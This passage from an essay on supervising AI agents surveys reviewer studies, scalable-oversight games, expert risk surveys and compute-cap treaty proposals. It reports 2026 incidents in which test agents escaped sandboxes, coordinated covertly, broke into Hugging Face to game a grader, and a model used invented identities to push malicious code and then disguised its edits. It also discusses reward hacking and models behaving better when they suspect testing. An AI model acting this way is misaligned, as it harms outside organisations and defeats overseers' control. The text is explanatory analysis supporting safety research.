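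In the second experiment, people used different summaries to judge answers that the agent had already produced. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the designs. When people explained their mistakes, they often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

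Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display around the checklist and tested it on twelve new people. Each person judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements) to 77.1% (37 of 48). Judging from the detailed figures, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. People found errors faster with the new display, but when they missed one, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the old one.

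The samples are tiny, but the result is striking because the supervisors could have caught the agent's mistakes. Anyone with a browser can look up the price of an aquarium ticket. Supervision can evidently fail long before a system becomes more capable than the people in charge of it, which supports those who worry about careless delegation to systems of any capability.

Experts do somewhat better by concentrating their effort. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about how they supervise coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They set limits beforehand, agreed on a plan, divided the job into small pieces and reviewed the results, much as Lee advises. One read every line of code meant for serious software, while another let the agent "run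 wild" on prototypes. Some took shortcuts, assuming that the agent had done what its plan said or that code was correct because it had passed a test. They also found the code harder to understand because they hadn't written it.

It is less clear whether people lose their skills. Mitchell and colleagues cite a Polish study that Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The study covered 19 experienced doctors in clinics that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. Zhou warns that the patients may have differed between the two periods and that the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking.

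A more recent study found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors didn't get worse either. But all 13 had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so it can't show what happens to people who learn the job with AI from the start.

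Some critics expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people are supposed to authorise. The Norwegian results do not rule out adaptation, and neither does Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt its coding agent more often than newer ones.

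### How much one reviewer catches

An invented example shows how a reviewer's attention and understanding combine. An agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and 2 of them are harmful. A reviewer reads 500 actions at random, which is 5% of the total, and recognises 60% of the harmful ones she reads. Her chance of catching any particular harmful action is

0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03,

or 3%. She catches one about every 17 days, and in that time about 32 others get through. Her sample contains a harmful action only once every ten days on average, so the job is also extremely dull.

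If she judged every action she read perfectly, she would still catch only 5%. If she read 1,000 actions and stayed equally alert, she would catch 6%, but reading 500 in an eight-hour day already leaves her less than a minute for each. Twenty reviewers could read everything and catch 60%, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that supervision can cost so much that it defeats the purpose of using an agent.

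Choosing the 500 actions better helps far more. If an automatic filter picks the 500 most suspicious actions, and these include 80% of the harmful ones, the reviewer catches 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of the harmful actions. That is sixteen times as many, with no extra reading.

| Method | Harmful actions she reads | Share of those she recognises | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 5% | 60% | 3% |
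| Random sample, perfect judgement | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Filter | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Filter, but most harm is beyond her understanding | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Reading everything, but most harm is beyond her understanding | 100% | 5% | 5% |

The last two rows cover a system much more capable than its reviewer. Suppose the agent designs drugs, and a harmful action is a small change to a molecule that will damage patients' livers in ten years. The reviewer can read everything about the change and see nothing wrong. If she recognises only 5% of such harms, she catches 4% of them with the filter, and only 5% even if she reads everything. The filter would probably get worse too, because its developers rely on people to identify which past actions were harmful.

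Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations measure their reviewers' judgement by planting known errors in an agent's work. A reviewer who stops finding them needs a break or more training. But people can plant only errors they understand. A reviewer might find 60% of the planted errors and still miss almost all the harms that nobody had thought of.

The calculation also assumes that catching a harmful action does some good. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a person who sees the evidence only after the action has taken effect, or sees the wrong evidence, isn't a meaningful control. One answer is to have a person review the few irreversible actions before they happen. In Anthropic's sample of agents, 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. Here that would be 80 a day, few enough for one person to review, though this still wouldn't help with the liver damage.

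### Formal and real authority

A reviewer who can't judge an action still has the right to forbid it, but that right may be worth little. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) explains why by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to belong to whoever has the relevant information.

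In their model, a boss and a subordinate have several possible projects, and some of them would be disastrous. With probability *E* the boss finds out which project is best for her, and chooses it. Otherwise she can't tell the projects apart. Picking one at random could be a disaster, so she does better to accept the subordinate's proposal if he is informed and their interests are similar enough. If he is informed with probability *e*, he has real authority with probability

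(1 − *E*) × *e*.

The boss keeps her formal authority throughout. She could overrule him at any time, but she has no reason to.

If the subordinate is an AI system that always has the relevant information, and its manager has time to investigate only 5% of its proposals, the system has real authority over the other 95%, even though the manager signs every one. If a more capable system's proposals are harder to investigate, *E* falls and the system gains more real authority. So decisions can pass to AI without any change in the rules about who makes them.

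How much this matters depends on how often the project that the subordinate prefers is also the best one for the boss. Call that probability α, and let *B* be the value to the boss of her best project. Leaving out the cost of investigating, she can expect

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*.

If *E* is 0.05 and *e* is 1, she gets about 99% of *B* when α is 0.99, but only 52.5% when α is 0.5. If she investigated 80% of the proposals, she would still get 90% of *B* when α is 0.5. The outcome therefore depends more on whether the system's aims match the supervisor's when she knows less.

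For AI, the model is too optimistic in two ways. The boss knows how closely the subordinate's interests match her own, but people may not know this about an AI system, especially one waiting to make a treacherous turn. The model also assumes that the boss merely gains nothing when their interests differ, whereas a misaligned AI system could seriously harm its supervisors.

The problem is much older than AI. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that people choose an agent for his specialised knowledge, and so "the principal can never hope completely to check the agent's performance". Patients can't check a surgeon's technique, yet most of them benefit from surgery. They rely on licences, second opinions, the surgeon's record and the threat of a lawsuit. Some of these safeguards have counterparts for AI. For example, a company can get a second opinion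 from a different model. But the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter a language model, and licensing surgeons works partly because the examiners are surgeons too, while no human examiner could match a system that outperforms every human.

### When checking is easier than doing

People can supervise a system that knows more than they do if they can tell its good work from its bad, which can be much easier than doing the work. For example, finding the two prime numbers that someone multiplied to make a 600-digit number can be hopelessly difficult, but if an AI system claims to have found them, a laptop can check the answer immediately by multiplying them. The supervisor would catch a wrong answer no matter how much more capable the system was.

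Plenty of useful work is at least partly like this. A programmer can run a program, and an engineer can load a model bridge until it breaks. People can also require answers in a form they can check, such as a proof that a computer verifies line by line. And they can use AI to help them check. If one model lists the likely faults in another model's 300-page design, the reviewer can start with those. People can then do the task Bainbridge called impossible, at least for some kinds of work.

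Some AI safety research is easy to check, and some is difficult. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods reduced the misbehaviour significantly and largely preserved the models' general abilities. Public benchmarks measure all ten kinds, so people could supervise the research by checking whether each idea improved the scores, even if they couldn't have thought of the idea themselves, provided that the benchmarks measured what they cared about.

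Often no such score exists, and somebody has to judge an idea before anyone tries it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this by asking them which proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. To make the answers reliable, the study had researchers discuss their disagreements before settling on their scores, and kept only judgements the researchers were strongly confident in. It estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with these answers 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

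The test has only 92 pairs, so a difference of a few percentage points could be luck. It also measures agreement with experts rather than which research would have succeeded, so a model with better judgement than the experts could get a low score. One commenter on the *TASTE* forum post doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Human researchers disagree with the answers about a quarter of the time, even though Baig and colleagues selected the pairs for confident judgements.

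Even so, the result should worry anyone who hopes to have AI supervise research that people can't evaluate. The AI researchers did well where people could already measure success, and Fable 5 did poorly where people had to rely on judgement. If that pattern holds more widely, AI assistance will extend human supervision least where people can't check the results themselves, which is where they most need help.

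### Weaker models supervising stronger ones

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how supervision holds up as the gap in capability grows. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" supervises and a "Houdini" tries to defeat the supervision. They rated the players with Elo scores, which chess players also use. A player who is *D* points behind an opponent wins with probability

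1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

so a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Each model got one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's general capability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They then estimated how often supervision would succeed against a system 400 points more capable in general than the Guard.

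| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

Supervision did badly in all four games at this gap. The result for Debate was much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

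The trends behind these estimates are more encouraging. In every game except Backdoor Code, greater general capability helped the Guards more than it helped the Houdinis. Stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were more likely to produce a working flaw, but those flaws were no more likely to get past the Guard. Within the range of models tested, greater capability didn't automatically make a system better at deceiving its supervisor.

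The estimates already allow for supervision in stages, which many researchers hope will let people control systems far more capable than themselves. People use a weak model they trust to supervise a slightly stronger one. If that works, they trust the stronger model and use it to supervise the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the chances for each stage multiplied together.

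Whether the stages help depends on who has the advantage when the two sides are equally capable. Suppose the target is 400 points ahead, and each extra point of general capability adds one point of skill at the game. If equally capable players are evenly matched, supervising the target directly works 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two stages of 200 points gives a 24% chance at each stage but only a 6% chance that both succeed, so the extra stage makes things worse. Now suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini. Direct supervision then works 50% of the time. With two stages, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four stages, the chance that all succeed falls to 52%. A chain of supervisors therefore works best when checking is easier than deceiving, and even then, adding stages beyond some point lowers the chance of success.

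These games differ greatly from real supervision. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, so the results don't show how a system with its own reasons for deception would behave. Many of the flaws in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a human programmer, and in Wargames a model only had to describe an escape to a narrator. The debaters always opposed each other, whereas two advanced systems might cooperate against the judge. But real supervision could also be easier than the games, because a supervisor could combine people, several models, tests and access to a system's internals. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts, but decent evidence that supervision gets harder as the capability gap widens, unless people find tasks and methods that favour the supervisor.

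Together with the studies of human reviewers, this partly supports each side of the dispute. For work that people can check easily, supervision could work even when the system is far more capable than they are, and the main danger would be that they don't check. For work that people can't check, supervision depends on the size of the capability gap, and past some point the person in charge has formal authority but little real control. Such work includes long-term strategy and much of research, which people have strong reasons to delegate. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

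Supervision also has to keep succeeding. Engels and colleagues consider what happens if developers repeatedly bring new systems under control, and a single failure would be permanent. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, the chance of still being in control after *n* attempts is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of having had no failures falls to one half after about 69 attempts. With two new generations of AI a year, that would take about 35 years. At a failure rate of 10%, it would take a little over three years. People could lengthen that time by supervising more reliably or by introducing new generations less often.

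## What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during two safety tests. A few months earlier, a chatbot's mistake had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, though the public didn't hear about it until September. Before these incidents, most evidence about supervising AI came from games, simulators and small studies, in which nothing terrible could happen.

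Two questions help separate the role of capability from the role of supervision in each incident. Would it have happened with a much less capable system? Would it have happened if people had supervised the system competently?

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of its 898 exercises, an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to know the most the models could do. According to OpenAI, most of the trouble was caused by a research model that it had trained to be persistent and collaborative and never intended to release. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol instead.

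Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But the agents found a way to leave messages for one another and then to get onto the internet, partly by exploiting previously unknown flaws. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched joined the message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

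Many of the agents had exercises that couldn't be solved. Of the 898 exercises, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the exercises, but they believed that an automatic grader would check how they had got each code. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have just handed in the codes.

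OpenAI had several warnings. In May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the team on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response hadn't realised how much the agents were cooperating. By 8 July agents were back on the internet.

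Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's live systems, collected passwords and some private data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Activity on the message board then fell sharply. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after another alarm, and it then shut the test down. Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was going on, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that the company didn't know about it for a week.

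### The attack on an open-source project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found problems in one of its own tests later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In each run, an agent had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these didn't have to break out of anything to get online, because AISI had deliberately given them open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had also turned off the developers' filters. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

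In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

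This went on from 25 to 28 July. Nobody was watching the runs live, but AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving in an unusual way, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alarm. By then the maintainer had refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

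AISI couldn't tell at first whether the agent had thought it was in a fictional scenario. It later replayed the situation and reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Confusion about what was real therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the behaviour.

### The Chinese ship

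The third event involved no AI agent. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran that spring. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up the chatbot's answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made it look like any other intelligence. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel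 were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and found the mistake.

The chatbot was allowed only to search for information, combine it and write, and it did nothing else. People supervised every step, in the sense that a person asked each question and people decided how to act on the answers. The harm was a cancelled operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and a boarding can lead to an apology rather than a war.

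The analyst's trust in the chatbot may not be unusual. Research from the Wharton business school, described in Defense One (2026), found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results. They sometimes rely on a model's judgement even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Schuler adds that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

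### Would a weaker system or better supervision have made a difference?

It is fairer to judge supervision by the precautions organisations already knew about, because any supervision is easy to call incompetent after it has failed. Here, competent supervisors give a system only the access its task needs, check important claims against the original evidence, and stop the system when an alarm goes off that they can't explain.

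| Event | With a much less capable system? | Under competent supervision? |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Almost certainly not | Probably not |
| Attack on the open-source project | Probably not | Probably not |
| False report about the ship | Quite possibly | The false report would probably not have circulated |

Much less capable agents could not have carried out the July break-in, but they might still have attempted it. The July agents succeeded because they could find new flaws and build on one another's discoveries. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent that couldn't finish a spreadsheet task tried to get onto the internet and failed.

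According to AISI's figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. If those five were mostly weaker, as seems likely, this supports the idea that capability mattered. But a model that misbehaved as rarely as GPT-5.6 Sol would have about a 28% chance of no incidents in 44 runs. The Mythos 5 runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

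Supervision would probably have prevented both attacks too. AISI could have limited which sites its agents could reach, and OpenAI could have stopped its test on 27 June. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, in which software examines the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but staff would still have had to act on the alert. In June, they investigated an alert correctly and let the test continue.

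What counts as competent supervision also changes as models improve. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. This favours the view that capability and supervision are parts of one problem, because a more capable model can make existing supervision inadequate even if nobody relaxes it.

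The two attacks seem to have required both high capability and poor supervision, so we can't say that one was the main cause, any more than we could say which factor mattered most in Carlsmith's product of six probabilities.

The ship incident is different. People can make the same mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection found none. In the 2026 incident, a better chatbot might have identified the cargo correctly, and a much worse one couldn't have written a believable report. The risk of this kind of error may therefore be highest with systems of intermediate ability, which people trust more than they should.

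The case also counts against the view that autonomy is the whole problem. The chatbot had almost no autonomy, and a rule requiring human approval would have changed nothing, because people had already approved everything. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the officers had formal authority over the operation, but for a while the chatbot had much of the real authority. Somebody with the time and the right to look at the original intelligence did so, which saved the officers.

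The people involved in all three events meant no harm, so these events don't test the view that malicious people are the greater danger. Other events that month are relevant to that view. For example, Schuler reports that Anthropic had just stopped a user linked to Iran from using Claude to gather targeting information on American naval forces.

### Lowered safeguards and missing rates

Both OpenAI and AISI had removed protections that ordinary customers' models have. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its coding product, and found that the models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall by more than 99%. So we can't infer from what happened in July how often a customer's agent would attack someone.

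The lowered safeguards are less reassuring about the laboratories themselves. Companies will keep testing models without filters to learn what the models can do, and they test their most capable models before anyone else has access. An agent that gets out of a test can harm people who never chose to use it. OpenAI's research model did most of the damage, although the public never used it.

A handful of cases also doesn't give a useful rate. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these from Anthropic's own incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers after a faulty test environment connected them to the internet. When Anthropic later searched its records, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. It found the four incidents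 Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. That is one incident per 2.3 million flagged transcripts, and the rate would be lower if it included the transcripts the earlier scan did not flag.

Both figures are correct, but they describe different situations. One comes from capable models given a hard hacking task and an open connection, and the other from a huge number of runs, in most of which a serious attack may never have been possible. Anyone making a forecast for next year would need to specify which situation they mean and how often companies would create it. There isn't even a bad estimate for intelligence reports, because nobody has published how many of them analysts write with AI or how many errors get through.

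All three events were also very far from an existential catastrophe. Hugging Face could replace its passwords, the open-source project never accepted the code, and the ship sailed on. None of them shows how such failures would become permanent. They are better evidence about the early steps in the arguments, such as whether models will pursue a goal by unauthorised means and whether people will notice in time.

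### A failure of alignment or of security?

On the first of those steps, people worried about misalignment can point to the agents' goals. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. They were trying to pass a test, and they sought Hugging Face's passwords only because passwords, like internet access and allies, were useful for that. This was a small, real example of instrumental convergence in systems that nobody had told to seek power.

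OpenAI's records suggest that the habit came from training. One agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it got access to the hidden original, copied it and was rewarded for the result. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the research model. Agents also became more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a problem. If developers keep rewarding persistence and giving agents longer tasks, it is reasonable to expect more of this behaviour from more capable models. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last one.

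The incidents don't show that alignment must get worse as capability grows. OpenAI's research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so how OpenAI trained it probably explains much of the difference in their behaviour, and developers can change how they train models. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 had, but this is less encouraging because they also said more often that they were being tested. This pattern fits the theory of the treacherous turn, which predicts that a model will behave well because it suspects a test, but it also fits models that have simply become better at recognising tests.

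Many security specialists saw a more familiar kind of failure. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, urged colleagues to put it in perspective, while accepting that AI was making real advances in hacking. On this view, OpenAI ignored alarms and AISI gave hacking agents an open internet connection with nobody watching, and both mistakes could have been avoided without a theory of machine goals.

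This reading better explains why the attacks went undetected for so long than how they succeeded. Before restarting its tests, OpenAI closed the holes it had found, but the agents found another way out within about a day. Ordinary security relies heavily on repairing known flaws, which gives less protection against something that quickly finds unknown ones.

The two readings are compatible on July, because what happened required both the agents' motives and weak security, and someone can reasonably object to either. They differ mainly in their forecasts. The agents' motives may never matter very much if security can keep improving as fast as the agents do, but they will matter more every year if it can't.

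### Whether the agents went rogue

Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that the agents did not rebel. They see a contradiction in the usual story of a rogue AI, which is intelligent enough to overcome every obstacle yet carries out an instruction so literally that it ruins everything. They argue that a truly general intelligence that kept running into obstacles would step back and ask whether its plan still made sense. They describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue a story from the inside and can't recognise when it has become absurd. On this view, the Hugging Face attack shows the limits of AI's generality rather than a superhuman will.

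The description fits the attack rather well. Hundreds of agents broke into a company to get past a check that apparently didn't exist, and a sensible person might have asked whether an impossible exercise justified a crime. But the agents did reflect in a limited way, since they noticed the attack was out of scope and wrote down reasons for joining anyway. Archer and Suhendra could reply that noticing this doesn't amount to taking responsibility for the attack.

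Even if they are right about that, their argument settles less than the title suggests. It concerns which systems count as generally intelligent, and a system can be dangerous without being generally intelligent. Hugging Face lost the same data whether the agents had gone rogue or had merely extended a plot. MIRI fears a system that pursues a wrong goal very competently, and a system that can find unknown flaws but can't question its own plan is quite close to that. If the inability is permanent, it is a reason to keep decisions with people who can question the plan, so it supports the case against unsupervised autonomy more than the case against worrying.

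### What Kapoor and Narayanan changed

Kapoor and Narayanan, the computer scientists who described AI as a normal technology in 2025, responded to these incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They look for a position between the safety and security communities. They agree with security specialists that the incidents are mainly a security problem and that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and they think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they don't think old security methods are enough for increasingly capable agents, and they consider controlling such agents an unsolved research problem. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability if companies and governments invest in it.

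They also expect an extra dollar spent on control to do more good than one spent on alignment. They reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather identify particular dangers and defend against each of them. Hacking is urgent because agents can do all of it by themselves, whereas someone making a biological weapon still has to handle materials. (The contrast with biology is an illustration, but biological and military risks are both on their list.)

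They admit three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to what could go wrong while companies were developing and testing models, rather than after widespread release. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underrated how uneven AI's abilities are, so they underestimated how quickly it could improve in a field such as hacking.

Kapoor and Narayanan's first two admissions remove much of the support for their original argument. They had expected organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes were dangerous, and to want controls because badly controlled AI is unprofitable. But slow adoption didn't protect Hugging Face, which had never adopted the agents that attacked it. And OpenAI, which had as much expertise and as strong a commercial reason to avoid embarrassment as any company, restarted its tests two days after finding that agents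 had taken over an internal service. Kapoor and Narayanan overestimated what companies would do unprompted, and now sensibly want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

They think another of their predictions has held up, that dangerous behaviour would appear gradually. These agents became notorious while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. But the evidence covers only agents that were caught, so the known cases would look clumsy even if other agents had hidden their tracks well. Investigators are trying to narrow this gap in the evidence. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI has gone back through about 40,000 old transcripts looking for behaviour it missed. METR had so much material to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often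 unreliable.

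## Limiting capability or limiting autonomy

A government has reason to stop companies from building superintelligence if that is what it fears, but if it fears unsupervised machines, it could let companies build them and restrict what they do alone. Surveys usually ask experts about AI as a whole, which doesn't help governments choose between these policies. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead asked 272 experts about 24 separate risks, two of which roughly match these fears.

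### How the experts rated the two dangers

The experts answered anonymously in three rounds between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which they read one another's reasons between rounds and could change their answers. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, based on how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming nobody added new protections, and again assuming governments and companies took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

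| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Loss of human agency" covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI decisions that reduce human control. The experts estimated that, with pragmatic measures, all 24 risks would still have at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe, and only five would stay above 10%. Loss of agency wasn't among those five, so its estimate was between 5% and 10%, close to the 9% for AI pursuing its own goals. The experts therefore didn't clearly rank one danger above the other. The margins of error are also wide, with a range of about 15% to 27% for weapons and cyberattacks.

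These results give each side some support. Dangerous capabilities ranked first, but the definition includes capabilities that criminals misuse. Weapons and the concentration of power mostly concern what people do with AI, which partly supports Acemoglu and Huemer.

The study is a poor test of the slow handover because it stops in 2030. A loss of $100 billion is also far short of an existential catastrophe. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. One expert still put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 5% even with new measures, because cheap controls seldom address gradual disempowerment.

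The experts didn't say which measures would work. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals fell by eight points, perhaps because they thought the problem was tractable or because a high figure has more room to fall. They largely agreed that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI should be responsible for most of the risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that voluntary action won't be enough, because a developer that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages while everybody shares the benefit.

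### A treaty against superintelligence

That problem is why most people who want to limit capability propose a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts one that would ban developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing power. Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, now wants countries to ban superintelligence itself. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that inspectors could enforce a ban because the industry is so concentrated. Nearly all the most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Large data centres use as much electricity as small cities, and researchers have already followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images. If a country outside the agreement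 tried to build superintelligence, the members could respond with export controls and sanctions.

Yudkowsky and Soares would go further. Their book suggests that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Its companion website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as an illustration, written by people who admit they aren't policymakers. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes an international body that would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict research.

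A cap on computing power may not last unless research is restricted too. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer would need only 1/64 as much after four years, so an unchanged cap would allow a model that would have needed 64 times the permitted amount when the treaty began. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap or slow down the research, which is much harder to detect by satellite than a data centre is. Miotti accepts that within a few years, superintelligence might need so few resources that nobody could monitor its development, and treats this as a reason to act soon.

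In the Persuasion article *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan argues that a ban on superintelligence can't work. Kaplan says no clear test distinguishes a superintelligent system from today's, so a government that took the ban seriously would have to stop all advanced AI research. Large data centres also have many uses, and Kaplan compares assuming that one is for building superintelligence to assuming that every speedboat off South America is carrying drugs. Kaplan adds that the systems a ban would stop might design vaccines or prevent famines, and would regulate what people may do with AI instead.

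A compute cap partly answers the first objection, because governments can agree on a number without defining superintelligence, just as they can set a speed limit without a theory of dangerous driving. But the number will sometimes be wrong, and a cap that bans too much would mean losing some of the vaccines. The speedboat comparison is weaker than it looks, because inspectors can board a boat. An inspector who found tens of thousands of AI chips could ask what they were for, since streaming films doesn't require them. It would be harder to tell whether a company was using the chips to run its existing models for customers or to train a new one.

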